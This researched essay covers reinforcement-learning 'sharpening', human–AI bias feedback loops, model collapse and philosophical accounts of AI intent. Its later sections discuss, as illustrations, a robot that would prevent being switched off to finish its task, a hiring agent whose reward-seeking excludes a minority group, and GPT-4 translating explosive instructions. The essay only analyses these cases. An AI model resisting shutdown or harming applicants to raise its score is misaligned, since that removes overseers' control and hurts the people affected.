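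On a fairly easy test, sharpening worked for a while. Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion weights, reached 63.5 percent, but its score fell to 19.6 percent by the end of training. The sharpening reward favours answers that are too short, because short texts tend to have a higher total probability than long ones. The version trained on correct answers finished at 66.9 percent. On harder competition problems, tested with a newer model with 4 billion weights, training on correct answers was consistently better than sharpening. Two methods that sharpen a model's choices without any training did worse on these problems than ordinary sampling.

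These results show that the correctness signal matters, at least in small models. But the scores are for a single attempt, so they can't show whether the original model would have found the same answers with more tries.

Other researchers therefore allow many attempts and count a problem as solved if any of them is correct. Research reviewed in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models gain less on this measure as the number of attempts grows, and that some do worse than the model they started from. In an invented example, a base model has a 20 percent chance per attempt of solving each of five problems and a 2 percent chance of solving each of five others. Training raises the chance to 90 percent on the first five and lowers it to zero on the rest. The average score on one attempt rises from 11 to 45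 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model would probably solve all ten, while the trained model could never solve more than five.

Gai and colleagues trace this narrowing to two effects. Training can reward only solutions that the model produces, so a correct but rare solution may never get a reward. When two correct solutions get the same reward, the formula for the ideal trained model multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the more likely one gains more probability. The researchers reduced the reward for correct solutions in proportion to how likely they already were. In their experiments, this improved results both on single attempts and on many, so training on checked results does not have to cause the narrowing.

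Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in the weakest sense every proof is already in the base model, along with every mistaken one. If a proof takes five steps and the model has a 10 percent chance of finding each, it will find the proof about once in 100,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the chance for each step to 90 percent, it will find the proof about 59 percent of the time. Two researchers could agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether training gave the model a new ability or made an existing proof more likely.

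Neither side of this dispute supports Vallor's claim about the past. If training on checked results adds abilities, models can go beyond human data by practising. If it only brings out abilities gained in pretraining, a model trained to copy human text can already produce solutions that no human wrote, even if rarely. Anthropic's account of the 3-SAT discovery doesn't describe how the company trained the model, so we can't tell from it which happened there.

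### The claim about values

These results are consistent with a narrower version of Vallor's view. She told New Humanist that machines won't do better than people because their design makes them reflect "every decision pattern that brought us here", and that finding a new path takes moral imagination. A proof checker can verify a proof that nobody imagined, but no program can check whether a new idea of fairness is better than the old one. When developers train a model's values, the reward comes from raters or from principles people wrote, so the standard is people's present values.

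Models don't always reproduce the values of the people around them, so even this version is too strong if taken literally. In Cheung and colleagues' experiments, models were more altruistic than human participants when self-interest conflicted with the good of a group. A developer's idea of a good assistant may explain that difference, in which case the values are still human, but those of a smaller group. The conventions that emerge among interacting models are harder to trace to anyone's choice. But nothing in the experiments that produced them selected for fairness, and some of what emerged was prejudice. Models can evidently arrive at new norms, but present training has no way to reward norms for being better than ours.

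Moral change doesn't always need a new value, though. Opponents of slavery in the United States often argued that it contradicted a principle its defenders also professed, that all men are created equal. Finding a contradiction between stated beliefs is closer to mathematics, and a model could plausibly find one that people have overlooked. People would still have to decide which belief to give up.

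One could test this by training a model only on text from before some moral reform and seeing whether it reaches the reformers' conclusions through argument. The result would be hard to interpret, because most reforms had a few early supporters in print. A model that reached the same conclusions might have worked out the argument or copied a minority view from its training data.

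## What happens when people and new models learn from AI output?

Unlike an ordinary mirror, an AI system may change the people it learned from, because they read its answers and look at its pictures. Some of that output also ends up in the data that developers use to train later models. If each step in this loop between people and models strengthened a bias slightly, a mild prejudice could become a strong one without anyone wanting it to.

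### One trip round the loop

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments that tested this with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the group's average expression was more sad or more happy. The faces were computer blends of a sad and a happy photograph, so the researchers knew the right answer. Exactly half of the groups were sadder than the midpoint, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

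The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups of faces, again evenly split. The network classified 65 percent of the groups as "more sad".

Another 50 people first did the task alone and showed no lean overall (49.9 percent "more sad"). Then, in each of 300 further rounds, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers in these rounds shifted to 56.3 percent "more sad" on average, and to 61.4 percent in the last of six blocks. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that round, so they had picked up its lean rather than simply copying it.

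The bias toward "more sad" did not grow when people took the network's place. A second group who studied the first group's answers said "more sad" 54.8 percent of the time, about as often as the first group had. A third group, who saw the second group's answers, stayed close to 51 percent. This comparison slightly favors people, because the third group learned from answers with a bias of only about 5 points, while the network's bias was 15.

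Glickman and Sharot also lied to participants about who had given the answers, to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of their source. When they presented the network's answers as a person's, participants reached 55.3 percent in the last block. When they presented the human answers as an AI's, participants reached 54.6 percent, although the human answers had no such effect under their true label. So the network influenced people partly because it was more biased and partly because they thought it was an AI.

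The researchers suspected that the network had exaggerated the lean because the participants' answers were so inconsistent. Only 63 percent were correct. They retrained the network on two other sets of labels with the same slight lean, one almost entirely accurate and the other random.

| Labels used for training | "More sad" in the labels | "More sad" from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, except for 3 percent switched | 53% | 53% |
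| Participants' answers | 53% | 65% |
| Random, with a slight lean | 53% | 100% |

When labels are random, the faces don't help predict them, so the network does best by always giving the more common answer. The network can rely on the faces when nearly all the labels are correct, so more careful participants with the same bias toward one answer would have produced a much less biased network.

AI output can also make people's judgments more accurate. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. After they had worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised participants' estimates by about 2 points. Relative to the usual variation in people's answers, the two algorithms had equally strong effects, but participants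 believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

Glickman and Sharot also used pictures that anyone might see online. They asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85 percent of the results showed white men. Participants saw six faces, one of them a white man's, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32 percent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38 percent afterwards. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

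The researchers don't know how long these effects last. They also ran the loop only once in the main experiment, without training a second network on the answers of people the first had influenced. The experiment shows that each step can strengthen a bias, but not how much the bias would grow if the steps were repeated.

### Advice about strangers and job applicants

Stereotypes about women and men can do more harm than a bias towards seeing sadness. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on first impressions, with 782 participants. They looked at photographs of strangers and chose the words that best described each person's character. Earlier participants had rated how strongly each word fits the stereotype of a man or a woman. People began with a mild bias, choosing "male"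 words more often for men and "female" words more often for women.

Participants then judged new faces with what they believed was advice from an AI. In the first two experiments, the researchers had chosen the recommended words themselves. Stereotyped advice increased the participants' bias, and advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it.

In the second experiment, participants who received stereotyped advice ended up with 46 percent of the bias in the recommendations, while those who received the opposite advice ended up with 29 percent of the bias in theirs. Both groups began with a stereotyped bias, which could explain the gap even if people don't resist advice that challenges a stereotype. If that starting bias was 8.5 percent of the bias in the recommendations and the advice moved each group 37.5 points toward its recommendations, they would finish at 46 and 29. How often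 people took the advice is better evidence of resistance. They accepted "male" words for women as readily as "female" ones, but were less willing to accept "female" words for men.

In the last two experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote the advice as short descriptions, which made the challenging advice more persuasive than the bare words. Neutral descriptions removed the participants' bias in one experiment but not in the other, where they chose the neutral words less often. Allan and colleagues measured people's choices while the advice was on the screen, so their results show that people follow biased advice but, unlike Glickman and Sharot's, don't show that people keep the bias when they answer for themselves.

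Following the advice is enough to do damage if the decision is about a job. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five résumés. Two came from white men and two from Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified, and the fifth applicant clearly lacked the right experience. Anyone who rejected the fifth therefore had to favour one side, two to one. The AI recommendations were simulated, but the researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked such résumés. The results for well-paid jobs were:

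| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| White applicants only | 100% | 90% |
| Other applicants only | 0% | 9% |

Even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were still influenced by them, choosing white applicants far less often when the AI recommended only non-white applicants. Taking an Implicit Association Test beforehand seemed to make participants choose against stereotypes somewhat more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

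Kyra Wilson, the lead author, concluded in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". Each participant saw only one round with completely one-sided advice, though, so even that bias may not have been obvious. The advice was also easy to follow because the applicants were equally qualified, so participants had to leave out one good candidate and had little else to go on. The study therefore doesn't show whether they would have passed over a clearly better applicant on an AI's advice.

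Employers often present human review as the safeguard against a biased system. In one survey that Wilson cites, 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters' candidate lists on a real recruitment platform were fairer to women and men than those the platform's AI produced alone, and that more human deliberation led to fairer results. This is compatible with Wilson's experiment, in which people chose evenly when they had no recommendations. It may matter a good deal whether reviewers form their own opinion before they see the AI's recommendation.

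### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that people learned their mistakes from models just because both make the same ones. Spiro had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The outcomes were already known. For each of five topics, he then calculated how far people and models had overestimated the chance of a "yes".

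On questions settled before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the two patterns correlated at 0.87. On technology, for example, people and models both overestimated by 25 percentage points. The forecasters could not have learned these biases from ChatGPT, so Spiro concludes that the models inherited them from people.

The correlation would be good evidence for the origin claim if it were reliable, but it rests on five topics, one of which had only 16 questions from before ChatGPT, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The errors also depend on what happened in the world. If unusually few technological predictions came true in those years, people and models would both look too optimistic, even if neither had influenced the other. The same problem affects Spiro's finding that the three models' errors correlate at 0.77. Two forecasters who picked random numbers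 between 40 and 60 percent would have errors that correlate almost perfectly, because both would be too low whenever the answer was "yes" and too high whenever it was "no".

Spiro found no sign that the models' biases then spread to people. After ChatGPT's release, the correlation across topics was −0.28, though with so few questions the change could easily be chance. For a more direct test, he compared the site's forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, on 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared. The forecasts had moved towards both the models' answers and what eventually happened. The movement towards the models' answers was no longer significant once he allowed for the movement towards the actual outcomes.

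This result is weak evidence that such biases don't spread. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. On 1 February 2023 ChatGPT was two months old, and none of the three models in the study existed yet. The site's forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. People who ask a chatbot about unfamiliar subjects are closer to the position of Glickman and Sharot's participants.

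### When models learn from models

Later models can pick up a bias from earlier ones even if no person adopts it. Developers take much of their training text from the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24 percent of the pages a web crawler can collect contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026. The share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. It ranged from 12 percent on the most widely linked sites to 28 percent on the least linked, such as those of small businesses and local clubs.

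*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about training models on AI output. It describes model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. At first the models lose rare cases, and later their output hardly varies at all.

A small example shows how rare cases disappear. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 human texts describes a certain rare illness. A model learns this proportion exactly and writes 1,000 texts, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of them mentions the illness is

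0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent.

If each generation of a model writes 1,000 texts to train the next, a rare illness that starts out in one of those texts can disappear by chance. Once a generation writes nothing about it, no later model can recover it. The probability that the illness has vanished is about 73 percent after five generations and about 84 percent after ten. A subject that fills half of the texts would typically gain or lose only one or two percentage points per generation. Real training sets are much larger, but they too contain things that appear only a few times.

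Chance alone can make the illness more or less common in any one run, but its average share over many runs stays at 1 in 1,000. A low temperature consistently favours the more common answer. If every model writes at a temperature of 0.5, a 60/40 lean towards answer A in the human data becomes 69 percent in the first model's output, 84 percent in the second's and 96 percent in the third's.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using text from Wikipedia. The models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict real text, rose from 20 to 28 when later rounds included none of the original text. Performance declined only slightly when they kept a random tenth of the original text in each round.

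### Keeping the human data

Developers normally keep their old text when they collect more. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new output to all the earlier data. In the example of the rare illness, adding would keep the original text in the collection permanently. Even in the worst case, that text would make up 1 in 11,000 texts after ten generations.

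The researchers also proved a more general result for simple linear models. If each generation replaces the data, it adds about the same amount of error as the one before, so the total grows without limit:

1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + …

If the data accumulate, the newest output is a smaller and smaller part of the collection. The error added by generation n shrinks in proportion to 1/n², and the total never exceeds about 1.65:

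1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

More data alone is not enough. If a developer makes the collection just as large but fills it entirely with the latest model's output, the terms shrink only in proportion to 1/n, and their sum still grows without limit, though slowly.

In experiments with small language models that wrote children's stories, replacing the training data with the previous model's output made each generation worse at predicting the original stories. Adding the output to the existing data kept performance the same or improved it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the first data set, whoever wrote it. In a model that generated faces, error still rose slowly when the data accumulated, and the faces lost minor details such as glasses.

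Keeping human data may also limit a bias without removing it. If half of every new training set in the earlier 60/40 example is the original human text, the share of A in the training data rises only to 75 percent and stays there, while the models' output settles at 90 percent. The human text keeps the models from producing only A, but they still exaggerate the original lean considerably.

Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 earlier papers. In one case they describe, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group of researchers called this collapse because the model had become worse, and another called it evidence against collapse because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, and his colleagues argue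 that the catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions, above all that developers throw away all their old data. They consider the loss of rare cases a real threat, and say it could harm marginalised groups most.

Researchers still disagree about how well accumulation protects against collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work suggesting that it only delays the decline, and that developers may need fresh human data in every generation. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter standard than a limit on the error, and counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable if models train only on synthetic data, and a sufficiently high share of real data is critical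 for stability. The evidence supports keeping human data, but it doesn't establish one safe proportion for all models.

These studies mostly concern unselected output. Training on checked results is different, because the check adds information that the earlier model did not have. For most other text, developers need to know which pages people wrote. Visokay and colleagues estimate that almost no pages contained AI text before 2022, but pages that old can't cover later events, and detectors of AI text in newer pages are unreliable. One of the two detectors they used caught only 15 percent of the machine-written text in a test on languages other than English, so they used it only on English pages.

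## Does being a reflection rule out intent?

Whether being a mirror would rule out intentions in AI depends on what an intention is. Here, to intend an outcome means to aim at it by choosing an action because it will bring that outcome about. A mirror image never aims at anything, so if AI is a mirror, it may seem to have no intentions.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean "aboutness", which does not necessarily involve intending to do something, as Protevi (2016) notes in teaching material on John Searle. The belief that Paris is in France is about Paris, but a person can hold it without trying to achieve anything.

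Intent also differs from consciousness. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish agency, which includes planning and self-control, from experience, which includes pain and hunger. A driver absorbed in conversation may brake before a bend to stay on the road and hardly be aware of doing it.

Having a purpose is also different from having an intention. A kettle is for boiling water, but that purpose belongs to the people who make and use kettles. Something with aims may also pursue ones its makers didn't have in mind, as when a sheepdog chases cyclists.

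### Reasons, desires and plans

People speak of intention in three ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). Someone can intend to review a book next week, open the book with the intention of reviewing it, and turn the pages intentionally. Philosophers disagree about which of these explains the others.

*Intention* (Anscombe, 1957) defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, roughly the sense that asks for a person's reason. Someone who replies "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question. "I was startled" may explain why someone knocked a cup off a table, but it is a cause, not a reason.

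In one of Anscombe's examples, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. He moves his arm to work the pump, and works the pump to fill the tank. If he wants to kill the people inside, their deaths are the last link in this chain of reasons. But he may know about the poison and say that he was only doing his job. Anscombe holds that this reply is not among the answers that mark an action as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the poisoning intentional but says that the man did not intend it. They disagree about whether to call the poisoning intentional, but on both views a person can knowingly cause a death without aiming at it. Anscombe also asks whether people can settle what they intended just by saying so, and the same question applies to a chatbot's account of its own reasons.

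Donald Davidson held that a person acts for a reason only if that reason causes the action. *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”* (Speaks, 2004) explains that such a reason combines a favourable attitude towards some kind of action with the belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants light and believes the switch will provide it, and he unknowingly alerts a burglar. He turns on the light intentionally, but he does not alert the burglar intentionally, because he has no such desire or belief about the burglar. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson insisted on causation because people often have many reasons for an action but act on only one.

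A desire and a belief can cause a movement without making it intentional, as Davidson saw. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows that he could do this by letting go. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip by accident. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't intend it. For the movement to be intentional, they would have to cause it "in the right way", which has proved hard to define.

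Bratman (1984) argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that intentions can't be reduced to desires and beliefs, because people use them to build plans. Someone can reasonably want to play basketball today and to finish a paper, knowing there isn't time for both. But intending both would be irrational, because no workable plan could include them.

Bratman also imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each has a target that is hard to hit, and the games are linked so that nobody can hit both. He can reasonably try for both, and if he hits one through skill, he hits it intentionally. But he can't rationally have intended to hit it. He was trying just as hard for the other target, so he would have had to intend to hit both, which he knows is impossible. On this view, a person can aim at something without intending it. A chess program that works out every move afresh aims to win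 but has no settled plan. An AI agent that writes a list of steps, keeps to it and revises it when two steps conflict comes closer to having intentions in Bratman's sense.

### A test for machines

Because a program's own account of its reasons may be unreliable, some computer scientists define intent by what a system would do if circumstances were different. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a rough version in which an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would have acted differently had the action not affected that outcome.

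*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea. Alice waters her plants, but she would not want to if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect.

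The same test applies to software that screens CVs. Suppose a company lets an AI agent choose 100 people to hire and gives it one point for each person who stays a year. (All the figures are invented.) If the agent ignores applicants' addresses, 60 stay. If it favours people who live near the office, 80 stay, because people with short commutes are less likely to leave, but the agent loses 5 points for looking up the addresses. It favours nearby applicants because that earns it 75 points rather than 60. Few members of one minority live near the office, so the minority's share of hires falls from 30 to 10 percent.

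In a simplified form of Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent that follows policy π when it could have followed π′ intends a set of outcomes O if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with O fixed as it would be under π].

Here U is the agent's score and E is its expected value. The set must also contain nothing unnecessary, so the condition must fail for any smaller set. The table shows what happens when the company guarantees one outcome at a time.

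| What the company guarantees | Score if the agent favours nearby applicants | Score if it ignores addresses | Role of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 | 60 | – |
| 80 people will stay | 75 | 80 | Aim |
| Those hired will have equally short commutes | 75 | 80 | Means |
| The minority's share will be 10 percent | 75 | 60 | Side effect |

In the second and third rows, the agent would stop looking up addresses, so it intends both that people stay and that they have short commutes. Short commutes are a means to people staying, because the agent gets points only for that. It would still favour nearby applicants if the minority's share were certain to be 10 percent anyway, so it does not intend that share.

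Under a different reward, the same kind of exclusion can be a means to the agent's goal. Suppose the company rewards the agent for predicting whom its former recruiters would have chosen, and those recruiters often rejected members of the minority. If the agent marks the minority down to match the recruiters' choices, it intends the lower marks, even if it dislikes no one.

Many simpler screening programs could not pass the test. A program that multiplies each item on a CV by a fixed weight will keep favouring nearby applicants even if the company guarantees that everyone will stay. The developers' training procedure might have produced other weights if commutes had made no difference to whether employees stayed, but in that case the developers and their procedure selected the rule for its results, and the finished program only carries it out.

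The rough version of the test fails when someone has more than one sufficient reason. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Considered separately, neither death seems intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were all certain to happen anyway. Here, that set contains both deaths.

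Ward and colleagues keep this solution but object to another part of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. They imagine a program that recommends videos and gets a reward for the time people spend watching. It gets the most reward if the user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't make that happen. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program would intend only that outcome. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a system can intend an outcome only if, according to its own model of the world, its decision causes that outcome.

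In a behavioural version of the test, GPT-4 was told to make a user say "banana" once. When the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but kept going if the user had mentioned an apple. One would expect this if GPT-4 was aiming to make the user say "banana".

Another trial shows how the test can mislead. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once that outcome was assured. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

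The banana result is open to a similar doubt. A model that merely continued the conversation plausibly would also stop hinting, because a person who had won the game would stop. A thermostat passes a simple version of the test too, since it leaves the boiler off if a log fire is keeping the room warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. Functional intent, meaning intent defined by how a system chooses and adapts, is therefore best treated as a matter of degree, because the hiring agent could respond to a new contract, a new bus route or a change in the law, while a thermostat responds only to temperature.

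### The argument from reflection

The inference from mirror to mindlessness can now be set out in full:

1. The system copies its behaviour from people.
2. A copy of intentional behaviour has no intent.
3. Therefore the system has no intent.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first fits a base model fairly well but is less convincing for a model trained on checked results, which can arrive at an algorithm nobody had written. One could reply that such a model still learned to reason from human text. But in that sense students also copy their behaviour from their teachers, and the second premise would imply that students have no intentions.

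The second premise is true of recordings. A film of a burglar climbing through a window has no intention of getting into the house, but an apprentice who learned the trade from that film does. The film shows the same movements every time, whereas the apprentice tries the back door if the window has bars. A mirror image also disappears when its object walks away, but a coding agent that meets an unfamiliar error still has to do something, even with nobody in front of it to reflect.

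The agent has functional intent if it has learned to keep trying different ways past new obstacles until it reaches a particular result. This holds even if, as a defender of the mirror view could say, it is copying the general human pattern of trying something else when the first attempt fails. Its persistence may well come from that pattern.

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe describes a man who goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If a list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit".

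Pretraining is like a detective listing what a shopper buys. When the model's predictions differ from the text, the training program changes the model, just as the detective would correct the list if it differed from the purchases. But someone else could later use that list to do their own shopping. In the same way, a model that began as a record of what people wrote can later guide an agent that changes files, sends messages or rejects applicants.

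Learning from human data doesn't rule out intent in a system, just as learning from other people doesn't rule it out in a child. But if a model would produce the sentence "I want to help you" simply because people often write it, the sentence is poor evidence that the model wants anything. Better evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as behaviour that copying wouldn't predict or the workings of the model itself.

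### Are the aims its own?

Defenders of the mirror view have a better reply: a machine's aims are always borrowed from people. Searle gave the best-known argument for this in 1980. He imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers might convince people outside that he spoke Chinese, but he would understand none of it. He concluded that running a program is never enough to make a machine's symbols about anything, and that they have meaning only for the people who write the program and read its output.

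Philosophers call this borrowed aboutness derived intentionality, in contrast to the original intentionality that people have. The lecture notes *Searle: Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* give the example of a chess computer, whose intentionality is probably at most derived from its programmer's. This matters for intent because, on most accounts, a system can aim at checkmate only if some state of it is about checkmate. Searle allowed that a machine could have original intentionality, but he thought it would need the causal powers of a brain, which a program alone could not supply.

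Daniel Dennett rejected this contrast. He described an "intentional stance", in which one treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires and predicts that it will do whatever makes sense given them. This is the practical way to play against a chess computer, because players can't follow its calculations but can consider which move would help it win. Dennett held that if the strategy works reliably and in detail, there is no further fact about whether the system really has beliefs and desires. Searle thought this made whether a system has a mind depend on the observer.

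Dennett also imagined someone who wants to survive until the twenty-fifth century in a frozen capsule and builds a robot to protect it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots for centuries without help. By Searle's standard, its aims are only derived, because they serve the person in the capsule. But natural selection shaped humans in much the same way, as vehicles that helped genes survive. If that history doesn't make human aims derived, Dennett argued, the robot's history doesn't settle the matter either. Searle could still answer that brains have some physical power the robot lacks, but that would be a claim about what the robot is made of, not about where its aims came from.

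A related objection is that an AI system has no body and no needs, so nothing is at stake for it. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in the 1960s that living things have concerns because they must keep taking in matter from their surroundings or die. A language model has no such need, and although it may write that it hopes to win a game, the result won't feed or hurt it.

This is a good reason to doubt that anything matters to the model, but a weaker reason to deny that it aims at anything. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that, to fetch coffee, has to find beans, operate the machine and prevent anyone from switching it off. On their definition, it intends all three. It would resist being switched off even if its existence meant nothing to it, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off.

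The objection does support Bersini on one point, since a hiring agent with functional intent might have no feelings. The agent could still exclude people as a means to an end.

### Do a model's words mean anything?

Another way to defend the mirror metaphor is to argue that a model lacks the intentions that language requires. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't have them.

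For the first step, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If she thinks the object is an animal and it turns out to be a cricket bat, most people would say that her statement was false, even if everyone else could see the cricket bat. What she said therefore depends on what she intended. They extend this to pronouns, to words like "tall", and then to all language, since any string of sounds could mean something else in another possible language. The intentions they require can be implicit. Sita needn't think about conventions, as long as her thought about a flying mammal explains why she says "bat".

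In the second step, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model has no way of knowing whether the numbers it receives stand for text, images, proteins or brain scans. The same kind of network can process all of these. A language model receives each token only as a number, and tokens often don't match units of meaning. If a model has any implicit intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye write, these are to predict missing tokens. People find its answers useful because they supply the meaning themselves, as they might if an ant happened to trace an English sentence in the sand.

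Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen disagree. In their example, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye report, Lucy has never heard of Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. She is still talking about Peano when she repeats the claim, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model also gets its words from such a community, so its words can refer to the same things.

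Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with Saul Kripke's point that to borrow a name's reference, a speaker has to intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very slight, since most speakers couldn't describe it. They admit that they see no clear argument either way about whether models can have it.

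The technical part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case is weaker than they suggest. They say that a model represents "bat" with the same list of numbers, or vector, whichever meaning the word has, but this is true only at the start. Each layer of the network then adjusts the vector according to the surrounding words, so "bat" soon has different numbers in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. It may also be true that nothing in the numbers shows that they stand for language, but the same could be said of nerve cells, which send similar electrical pulses whether a signal began in the eye or the ear. The reasons given for ruling out communicative intentions in a model are therefore not decisive, though none of this proves that a model has them.

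Their argument is also hard to reconcile with the mirror metaphor. Other philosophers have suggested that a model's output might have meaning in the way that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* does, even though the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the photocopy has meaning, but they think it does only because the copier preserves what Carson wrote, and they deny that language models preserve meaning in this way. So someone who uses their argument to show that a model has no intent has to give up the idea that it faithfully reflects the meaning of its sources.

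Even if they are right about meaning, they have ruled out only the intent to communicate. A chess program's moves don't communicate anything, but it can still aim at checkmate. The hiring agent could favour nearby applicants in order to reduce departures without producing a sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen's view doesn't settle whether a system has aims either, since a word could refer to Peano even if whatever produced it had none.

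### The case for minds in language models

Some philosophers argue that language models have, or may have, beliefs and desires. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) ask two questions. The first is whether a model has internal states that represent the world, and they conclude that language models meet the main conditions in several leading theories of representation. The second is whether a model has stable dispositions to act, as something with desires would. They find some evidence of such dispositions, particularly in games, but consider it inconclusive. Separating the questions is useful because a system could represent the world accurately without having desires.

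Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) defend the much stronger view that advanced language models understand, believe, want and intend. They object to starting from the low-level mechanism and concluding that a model "just" predicts tokens, since a person is in the same sense just a collection of cells. They start instead with what models plainly do, such as answering questions and making suggestions. If a model answers a question, they argue, it presumably knows something, and whatever knows something has beliefs. They reason similarly from action to intention.

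The difficulty is in starting from the fact that a system answers questions. An automated telephone line also "answers" questions, and nobody infers that it has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever have argued elsewhere that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but persists with modern language models. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that a better performance may only make the illusion stronger. Their second point is more serious, because models can improve at long conversations. But it can't be taken too far, because if no performance could count as evidence of a mind, people would have very little reason to attribute minds to each other.

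### The model or the character?

If a chatbot has intent, that intent may not belong to the model. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a chatbot plays a role, like an actor improvising a scene. A base model can continue a text in almost anyone's voice, and the conversation so far determines which character it produces. On this view, when the character says it wants to live, its words no more report the model's wishes than an actor's lines report the actor's.

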